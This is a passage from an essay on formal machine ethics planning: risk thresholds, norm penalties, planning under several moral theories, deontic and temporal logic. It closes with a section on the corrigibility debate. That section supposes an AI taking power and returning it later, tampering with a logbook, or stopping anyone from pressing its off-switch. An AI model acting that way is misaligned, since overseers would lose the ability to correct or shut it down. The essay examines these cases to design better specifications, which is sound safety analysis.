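| 1 | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.004% | 10 |

The third column is 0.99ⁿ for n steps. If an annoyed person lowers the value of the final state by 10, the expected loss is 0.1 however long the plan is. A planner that maximises the expected value of the final state therefore assigns the same expected loss to a ten-step plan and a thousand-step plan, even though the longer plan is almost certain to violate the prohibition.

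### Zero, a threshold or a price

When outcomes are probabilistic, a designer has to decide what G¬p means. It could mean that the probability of p must be zero, that this probability must stay below some limit, or that each violation incurs a penalty.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), keep the task separate from the ethics. Their planner maximises the value of the task subject to a moral constraint on the policy. One version, which they base on divine command theory, has a set of forbidden states and requires a zero probability of entering any of them:

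T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f

As written, this test also covers states that the policy never reaches, so a forbidden state that leads only to itself fails it under every policy. The constraint given to the solver avoids this problem by multiplying each probability by how often the policy reaches the state and takes the action, which is zero for unreachable states.

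The objection to a zero limit is that almost everything carries some risk. A delivery robot in a busy corridor always has some chance of hitting someone, so an accurate model might leave no acceptable policy. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and say that the developer should then reconsider its moral implications. A designer who rounds small risks down to zero gets a less accurate model in which the same journey is acceptable, so whether the robot may move depends on the rounding.

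A threshold avoids this. In another of their versions, each neglected duty has a penalty, and the expected total, with later penalties discounted, must not exceed a tolerance τ. But any threshold must specify the period it covers. A robot allowed a 1% risk at each step can have a 63% chance of at least one breach in 100 steps. Keeping the risk below 1% over all 100 would require a limit of about 0.01% per step. If the limit covers a whole plan instead, the risk accumulates in the same way over 100 plans. A threshold also doesn't penalize risk below the limit, so the planner would accept a risk of 0.9% instead of 0.1% to arrive one second earlier.

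The tolerance in a moral constraint can matter as much as the ethical theory behind it. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) considers a car with right of way that either continues or lets others merge. One constraint, modelled on the Golden Rule, limits how much the car's action may lower any other agent's expected value. Another, modelled on act utilitarianism, requires an action whose total expected value for the others is within a tolerance τ of the best. As the tolerance varied, the two constraints produced different policies, except that both could lead to a car that always continues.

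Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest loss of task value that a constraint causes in any state, compared with an unconstrained planner. Their method met the moral requirements in driving simulations. In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and needed less time with the method than when they changed the decision-making model directly.

The remaining option is to penalize each breach. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot incurs a penalty equal to a norm's weight for each step at which it suspends that norm. During such a step, the norm's automaton stays in its current mode, as if the step had not happened, so a breach no longer makes the rest of the history count as a violation. A dirty room has a weight of 1, interrupting someone's conversation 5, damage to the robot 200, and injuring a person 40,000.

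A risk costs its probability times the weight. In the broken-glass scenario, where the person has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step, leaving the glass for a single step costs at least

1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001

Vacuuming up the glass carries a penalty of only 200. If the robot can warn the person instead, there is an 80% chance that they will still be on the phone when it arrives one step later, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call.

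These weights also determine when the robot would risk someone's safety. Suppose it cannot give a warning. Leaving the glass forever incurs a loss of 100 for the dirty room plus 40,000 times the chance of an injury, if we ignore the discount on later injuries. The total is less than 200 whenever that chance is below 0.25%, and the robot would then protect itself and leave the person at risk. A higher weight on injury lowers this threshold but never to zero, so weighting a prohibition has the same weakness as PDDL3's penalties, because a large enough gain can always justify a breach.

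Svegliato and colleagues object that Kasenberg and Scheutz's method cannot guarantee ethical behaviour, because weights govern both the task and the ethics. The objection is only partly fair, since Kasenberg and Scheutz allow for a separate task reward that comes second to the norms. It does apply when the task is itself a norm, as cleaning is for their robot. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their method also takes exponential time in the number of norms and requires the robot to know all the transition probabilities.

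Ranking harm above everything else avoids setting a price. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, first minimise expected harm and then choose the policy that does the most good among those that remain. Their measure of harm is

harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired, where 0 < ε < 1

If Rob takes Adam's toy and gives it back, he causes one harm and repairs it, which leaves a score of ε. Leaving the toy alone scores 0, so repair never fully makes up for a wrong.

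Expected harms are seldom exactly equal, though, so a tiny difference in harm usually settles the choice, as it does with strict ranks and finely graded scores. A designer could treat small differences as ties, but would again need a threshold.

### Planning under several moral theories

The designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) lets a planner use several theories at once, ranked or on equal terms. It adapts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, which means imagining looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. For example, a company that spends money on a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives need not regret the decision if the research fails, because it accepted the risk for good reasons.

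For each policy and each history it could produce, the planner constructs an argument that choosing the policy was right. A history of a rival policy defeats that argument, according to a given theory, if two conditions hold:

1. The rival history turned out better by that theory.
2. The rival policy also had the better prospects by that theory at the time of the decision.

A higher-ranked theory that favours the original policy blocks the attack. The policy's non-acceptability is the total probability of its defeated histories, with each history counted once for every theory that defeats it. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

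The test case is an old dilemma in which Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and his neighbour Carla has some in her house. He can wait two hours for a delivery, with a 60% chance of dying in each hour, or take Carla's insulin without permission. One theory is utilitarian and gives each death a value of −10. Under the other, any policy with any chance of theft is wrong.

| Hal's policy | Possible results | Expected utility | Theory that objects | Non-acceptability |
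|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal dies 84%, survives 16% | −8.4 | utilitarian | 0.84 |
| Take the insulin | both live 60%, only Hal dies 15%, only Carla dies 15%, both die 10% | −5 | no stealing | 1.00 |

If the theories rank equally, Hal should wait, although he will probably die. The measure counts how likely an objection is but not how serious it is, so a certain theft outweighs an 84% chance of death. Only the ranking of the theories can express seriousness. If the utilitarian theory ranks first, it blocks the objection to stealing, and Hal should take the insulin.

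The printed formula for non-acceptability does not quite match this example. It counts every attacking argument, and since waiting has three possible histories, stealing would score 3 instead of 1. The choice is the same with either score, but under that formula a policy's score could rise just because the model divides a competing policy's outcomes more finely.

Kolker and colleagues then ran their planner on a longer version with 20 steps of ten minutes. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step he goes without insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance without hers. Hal can also leave money for Carla, and he may get caught on the way. The planner now treats Hal's welfare and Carla's as separate theories.

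| Theories and ranking | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 | steal |
| Carla above Hal | −10.21 | 0 | 0 | wait at home |
| Hal above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 | steal |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 | steal |
| Hal and "no stealing without compensation" equal, above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 | steal and leave the larger sum |

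Adding the ban on stealing no longer changes the choice, and it raises non-acceptability by only 0.128, probably because Hal often dies before he can reach the insulin, so most histories contain no theft. A theory that allows no chance of theft thus has little influence when a theft is unlikely to succeed. Kolker and colleagues say that the score partly recovers when the rule allows theft with compensation, but that test also ranks Carla's welfare lower, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

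The planner of Kolker and colleagues can also work towards an ordinary goal within a budget, which stops it from pursuing moral gains forever. Without a budget, a system that manages a company's investments might give to charity until the company was bankrupt. Unlike the planner of Svegliato and colleagues, Kolker's planner returns the least objectionable policy within the budget even when every policy is open to objection. But it has to compare the histories of all the candidate policies, and their number can grow exponentially, so Kolker and colleagues recommend it only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

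## Is an end-state value consequentialist and a prohibition deontological?

In the toy-sharing world, the two values that Grandi and colleagues call consequentialist need to hold only at the end of the plan, and the one they call deontological must hold throughout. Other values do not follow this pattern.

| | Depends only on the last state | Depends on earlier points too |
|---|---|---|
| **Consequentialist** | The children end up with equal shares. | Adam is happy for as much of his life as possible. Nobody is ever in pain. |
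| **Deontological** | Beth's coat is at the front desk by the end, as Rob promised. | Rob never steals. |

A classic utilitarian cares about happiness at every moment. Two lives can end in the same state and contain very different amounts of happiness, so no condition on the last state can tell them apart. LTLf cannot add up happiness, but it can count happy points. "Adam is happy at three points or more" is

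F(*happy* ∧ XF(*happy* ∧ XF *happy*))

If a designer writes one such formula for each possible number of happy points and gives them all the same rank, comparison by number favours the plan with the most happy points. This value is consequentialist, but it is neither an end-state condition nor a prohibition.

"Nobody is ever in pain" is G¬*pain*, which has the form of an invariant prohibition, but someone can hold this value because pain is bad whenever it occurs. The promise about the coat is FG *delivered*, an end-state condition, but Rob is bound to deliver it because he gave his word. Someone who merely thinks it good for coats to be where their owners can find them would write the same formula.

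Sorting values by states and actions, as Grandi and colleagues do, works better than sorting them by timing. For example, it counts the value about pain as consequentialist. But it wrongly counts the promise as consequentialist too, because *delivered* describes a state. It can also count a consequentialist's value as deontological. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some consequentialists include respect for rights among the good things to be maximised, which Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights" in 1974. Such a consequentialist could adopt property as a value, even though it is about actions. A deontologist could also adopt subsistence, on the grounds that each child has a right to a toy.

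Consequentialism and deontology disagree about what makes a choice right, and a value's formula contains neither theory's reasons. Whether anything can justify violating the value depends on its rank, not on whether it must hold at the end of the plan or throughout.

### Three ways to write a ban on theft

One difference between the theories does affect how a designer should write a value, namely whether the reasons they give are agent-neutral or agent-relative. A reason is agent-neutral if everyone has it, and agent-relative if it belongs to a particular agent. If thefts are bad in an agent-neutral way, everyone has reason to reduce them, whoever commits them. An agent-relative duty not to steal gives Rob a reason not to steal, but need not give anyone else a reason to help him keep it. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) classifies simple consequentialism as agent-neutral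 and deontology as agent-relative, and Schuessler (2020) calls this description of deontology commonplace.

Suppose a third child, Dan, joins the toy-sharing world. Adam has one toy, Beth has three and Dan has two. Adam is about to take two toys from Beth, one after the other. Rob can prevent this only by taking a toy from Dan and giving it to Adam, who will then be content.

| Value | Rob takes Dan's toy | Rob does nothing | Better choice |
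|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals | violated | violated | neither |
| Rob does not steal | violated | satisfied | do nothing |
| As few thefts as possible | 1 theft | 2 thefts | take the toy |

The published version of property, "nobody steals", does not favour either choice. Neither do the other two values, since every child ends up with at least one toy and the shares are unequal either way. A planner with the published value base would therefore treat the two choices as equally good. Someone who wants to maximise respect for rights needs the value that counts thefts, and a deontologist needs "Rob does not steal".

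Splitting property into one formula per agent does not produce the deontologist's verdict. Rob's theft violates his own formula but keeps Adam's from being violated, and doing nothing has the opposite effect. The two choices tie if the planner counts violated formulas, and are incomparable if it compares the sets of violated formulas by inclusion.

Grandi and colleagues assume that all agents share one value base. If that base contains "Rob does not steal" and no other ban on theft, Adam has a reason to stop Rob from stealing, even by stealing from him. The duty would be agent-relative only if each agent had its own value base, with a ban on its own thefts. Grandi and colleagues plan to drop this assumption in future work.

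A similar problem can arise between one agent's present and future actions. Suppose that Rob will steal twice next week unless he steals once today, and that he cannot yet control next week's plan. Over the two weeks, both options violate "Rob does not steal", so that condition does not distinguish them, but counting thefts favours stealing today. Many deontologists would still forbid today's theft, because they think an agent may not commit a wrong now to prevent similar wrongs later, including its own. A planner that evaluates only today's history also forbids it, but only because next week's thefts are beyond its horizon.

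### The paradox of deontology

If theft is wrong, two thefts seem worse than one, so it is puzzling that a rule against theft should forbid Rob to commit one theft to prevent Adam from committing two. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and Samuel Scheffler was prominent in pressing it in the 1980s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two versions of the objection. The first applies to theories on which everybody's rights give everybody equal reasons. If Beth's rights matter as much as Dan's, and Rob has the same reason to protect both, it is hard to see why he may not violate one right to save two. A deontologist can answer that the duty is agent-relative, so Rob's duty is to avoid stealing himself, not to prevent thefts in general. This answer does not resolve the second version, because following the rule still leaves the world morally worse. Critics add that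 it is unattractive to keep oneself free of wrongdoing when other people suffer as a result.

Nozick answered that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of any goal, and are not themselves a goal to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he based this on the separateness of persons. People often accept a burden, such as a painful visit to the dentist, for their own greater benefit later. Nozick argued that this does not justify imposing a burden on one person for the greater benefit of others, because no larger being exists that bears the burden and enjoys the benefit. In the example, Dan loses a toy and Beth keeps hers, and nothing that happens to Beth compensates Dan for his loss.

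The entry on Nozick objects that a utilitarian does not have to believe in any such larger being, and can hold from the start that it is rational to reduce total costs wherever they fall. One person's prudence is then a special case of this principle. Nozick therefore needs the further premise that costs and benefits can be balanced only within one person's life.

A more radical answer is that wrongs to different people do not add up, so two thefts are no worse than one. But harms to different people would then not add up either. Few deontologists accept that five deaths are no worse than one, or that a bystander has no reason to divert a trolley from five people towards one.

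### Redescribing duties as outcomes

Some philosophers, including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, have explored whether consequentialism can absorb deontological duties. The method is known as consequentialising:

1. Count actions as part of the outcome, so that a history with a theft is a different outcome from one without, even if both end in the same state.
2. Rank the outcomes so that the choices the original theory permits always lead to the best ones available.
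3. Say that those choices are right because they have the best outcomes.

To consequentialise Rob's duty, we can rank every history in which he does not steal above every history in which he does. Under this ranking, doing nothing has the better outcome in the example with Dan, although it leads to more thefts. We need a separate ranking for Adam's duty, with the histories in which Adam steals at the bottom.

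If this worked for every moral theory, calling a theory consequentialist would tell us nothing about it. In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown replied that some theories cannot be recast as consequentialist, given a suitably precise definition of consequentialism. His definition requires one ranking for all agents, which excludes agent-relative duties such as Rob's. It also excludes theories that allow moral dilemmas in which every option is wrong, because at least one option in any finite set must rank at least as high as the rest. One such theory is the Asimovian principle of Lindner and colleagues, which forbids both options in the trolley problem. Giving each agent a separate ranking can still accommodate Rob's duty, but it gives up the agent-neutrality that many people regard as central to consequentialism.

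A value base carries out the first two steps. Histories include actions, and the ranked formulas determine which histories are better. The planner then looks for a history that no other history outranks. This may be why Grandi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their approach should work with any notion of good action but is "probably a most natural fit for pluralistic consequentialism". On that view, which they trace to Amartya Sen, an agent judges its options by weighing several values that may conflict.

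Consequentialising resembles rewriting G¬p with a fluent that records breaches. Consequentialising counts the theft as part of the outcome, while the rewriting adds a record of the theft to the last state. Both are meant to leave the verdicts unchanged.

The same verdict can still rest on different reasons. Rob might leave Dan's toy alone because it is Dan's, or because histories in which Rob steals rank low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one advantage of deontology is that its duties are typically owed to particular people, which helps explain who has standing to complain about a breach. A ranking of histories does not show whom Rob owes the duty to.

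This can affect how a designer handles a new case. Suppose Dan tells Rob that he can have the toy. If the reason for the ban was Dan's claim to the toy, Dan has waived that claim, and the designer should add an exception for consent. But a ranking with Rob's takings at the bottom doesn't, by itself, show that consent matters.

### What one history leaves out

**Permission.** Many deontologists believe that some good acts are optional. Suppose Adam has three toys and Beth has one. It would be generous of Adam to give her a toy, but perhaps he does not have to. If the value base includes equality, the plan with the gift satisfies all three values and is strictly better than keeping everything, so a planner that accepts only non-dominated plans must choose it. If the designer removes equality, Adam may keep his toys, but the gift no longer counts as better.

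A designer could instead accept any plan that does as well as possible at the top two ranks and treat equality as an ideal. Consequentialists who require only a good enough outcome do something similar. The usual objection is that the cut-off is arbitrary, and the designer would likewise have to explain why the cut-off comes after the second rank and not the first.

Someone who pulls the trolley lever to save five people and someone who pulls it to kill a hated colleague on the side track can produce the same history. Deontologists who focus on intentions permit the first act and forbid the second, but no LTLf formula about the trolley, the lever and the deaths can distinguish the two acts. The double-effect test of Lindner and colleagues can, but only because it takes the agent's goal as a separate input and requires that no part of that goal be bad.

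**Causation.** Suppose the blood-delivery robot sounds its horn and a nurse drops a tray at the next time point. The history is the same whether the horn startled her or the tray was slippery, so any LTLf formula has the same truth value in both cases. LTLf can still express the distinction deontologists draw between doing harm and failing to prevent it, because a formula can forbid either an action or a state.

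Other distinctions are harder to express. Suppose a climber is about to fall to his death and drag his rescuer with him, and the rescuer cuts the rope. Some deontologists permit this because it only hastens a death that was about to happen anyway. The history contains the cut and the death, but whether the climber would have died anyway depends on a different history, in which the rescuer does not cut the rope. The tests for blameworthiness make such comparisons outside the formula.

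### "Will" and "ought"

G¬*steal* means that nobody steals in a given history. It does not mean that nobody ought to. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that temporal logic might be unsuitable for real-life norms because of this difference. His example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
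2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the illegal collection of personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal too. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

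To translate the act into LTL, he writes a prohibition on *personal* as G¬*personal*. In most deontic logics (logics of obligation and permission), an action is permitted if and only if it is not forbidden. "Personal collection is permitted" therefore becomes ¬G¬*personal*, which is equivalent to F *personal*. For compensation he defines a new operator, ⊗, where φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later. The act becomes four formulas, all true of the company's history.

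| Intended meaning | Formula | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Without an order, personal collection is forbidden, but destruction compensates for it. | ¬*order* → (¬*personal* ⊗ *destroy*) | The company destroys the information. |
| With an order, personal collection is permitted. | *order* → F *personal* | There is no order. |
| If personal collection is forbidden, so is medical collection. | G¬*personal* → G¬*medical* | The company collects personal information, so G¬*personal* is false. |
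| If personal collection is permitted, so is medical collection. | F *personal* → F *medical* | The company collects both. |

The formulas therefore classify illegal conduct as compliant. The mistake is easiest to see in the third formula, where G¬*personal* is supposed to mean that personal collection is forbidden, but means that it never happens. When the company breaks the first ban, it makes the condition for the second one false.

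Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", and a court order does not guarantee that anybody will collect anything. They instead write formulas that sort histories into three classes:

- Fully compliant: G(*order* ∨ (¬*personal* ∧ ¬*medical*))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬*order* ∧ *personal*) ∧ G((¬*order* ∧ *personal*) → F *destroy*) ∧ G(¬*order* → ¬*medical*)
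- Violating: F(¬*order* ∧ (*medical* ∨ (*personal* ∧ ¬F *destroy*)))

Every history belongs to exactly one class, and the company's history is violating because the company collected medical data without an order. Alechina and colleagues add that a more realistic version would forbid the company to read the data before destroying them, and would set a time limit.

A designer can fit these classes into a value base by putting "not violating" at rank 1 and "fully compliant" at rank 2, so that full compliance beats weak compliance, which beats a violation. This also addresses another of Governatori's concerns, that breaking a norm should not produce a contradiction. A history that makes a value formula false is possible but worse, and the "ought" comes from the formula's place in the value base. In contrast, when De Giacomo and Vardi use G formulas to describe how actions work, a history that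 makes one false is impossible.

Governatori had partly anticipated the reply. He concedes that his paradox defeats one translation into LTL, not LTL itself, and that one could work out which histories comply and write formulas to fit them. But he considers this useless, because people would already have done the legal reasoning by hand. He argues that any formalism without permissions will fail to represent most real laws, because permissions determine which prohibitions are in force.

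The formulas of Alechina and colleagues give the right answers, but they contain no counterpart to the phrase "permitted to collect personal information". They use *order* instead, because someone has worked out that under this act being permitted amounts to having a court order. If a later amendment also permitted collection with the person's consent, section 3 would need no change, because it refers to whatever permissions exist. But the designer would have to replace *order* with *order* ∨ *consent* throughout the formulas, including in the parts about medical information.

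This inconvenience is minor with three sections but becomes serious with a whole legal code. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) raises a similar objection, that translating a normative system into LTL by hand is prone to human error. It describes LTL as ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suitable for legal or ethical norms.

### Logics of agency

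Other logics can express permission or agency directly. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention Normative Temporal Logic, which extends a logic of branching time. This logic treats something as obligatory if it holds in every possible future that complies with a given set of norms, and as permitted if it holds in at least one such future. Permitting an act therefore no longer implies that it will happen.

Even so, Governatori conjectures that his paradox returns in any logic that defines permission as truth in at least one legal state. If a compensated violation still counts as legal, there is a legal state in which the company has collected personal information without an order. The logic would then treat both that collection and the medical collection as permitted. He notes that the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic.

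John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) starts from what an agent can bring about. At each moment, many histories are possible, and an action rules out some of them. An agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every history that its action leaves open. If Rob empties the bin, he sees to it that the bin is empty. If he leaves the job to Adam and Adam does it, the bin still ends up empty, but Rob did not see to it.

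Horty separates what ought to happen from what an agent ought to do. In one of his examples, a gambler can keep five dollars or stake them on a bet that pays ten dollars or nothing. The best history is the one in which she bets and wins, so on one standard reading it ought to be the case that she bets. It does not follow that she ought to bet, since she cannot see to it that she wins. In Horty's main account, an agent ought to see to something, roughly, if all of the agent's undominated actions guarantee it. Neither betting nor keeping the money dominates the other, so the gambler has no duty to do either.

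Grandi and colleagues suggest using Horty's notion of dominance to refine their comparisons between plans. Horty's account is a deontic logic, but it derives duties from the values of histories, which makes it a form of utilitarianism rather than a deontological theory.

### Final states, whole histories and accepting correction

A related debate in AI safety is about whether a system that cares only about final outcomes could accept correction. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes uses "consequentialist" for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on what happens along the way. He calls an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change its goals, and does not disable its off-switch or try to get people to press it.

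Byrnes suspects that corrigibility is incompatible with preferences purely about future states. He contrasts "the humans will remain in control" with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI could satisfy the second by taking power from people and returning it much later. In LTLf, the first is G *control* and the second is FG *control*. He proposes an AI that scores each plan both on its eventual results and on whether humans remain in control, then combines the scores, for example in a weighted average. With a weighted average, a large enough gain in results could outweigh human control. Ranking control above results would prevent this.

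One commenter objected that states can contain records of past events. If a logbook records every event, a preference about the whole history can become a preference about the logbook's final contents. Byrnes replied that an AI with this preference would tamper with the logbook if it could, and that if it couldn't, it would in effect have a preference about histories. The fluent *violated* works like a tamper-proof logbook because no action in the planner's model makes it false, but a real robot's memory might not be tamper-proof.

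Another commenter argued that whole histories are not enough either, since being able to switch an AI off is a matter of what would happen if people tried. Suppose a designer writes the requirement as

G(*press* → X *off*)

An AI can satisfy this formula by making sure nobody ever presses the switch, because the formula requires shutdown after a press but does not require that people be free to press it. The same commenter said that preferences over histories are still preferences over consequences, and called them the purest form of consequentialism. Byrnes later regarded this as a disagreement about terminology.

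He also cites an argument by Rohin Shah that resembles the worry about consequentialising. A restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, and ends up with the pizza he started with, seems to be wasting money unless he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. Any behaviour can be optimal for some preference over whole histories, so we can't tell whether an AI with such preferences will accept correction without knowing which histories it prefers.

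In later comments on *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, a critic asked Byrnes to define "the humans remain in control" mathematically in a simple toy environment, arguing that earlier researchers had made much more concrete attempts and failed. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise such a concept, and that he had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, not to offer a working plan. He also said he had become somewhat more sceptical of the approach. A planner that used G *control* would need a definition of the fluent *control*, which the temporal operator G does not supply.
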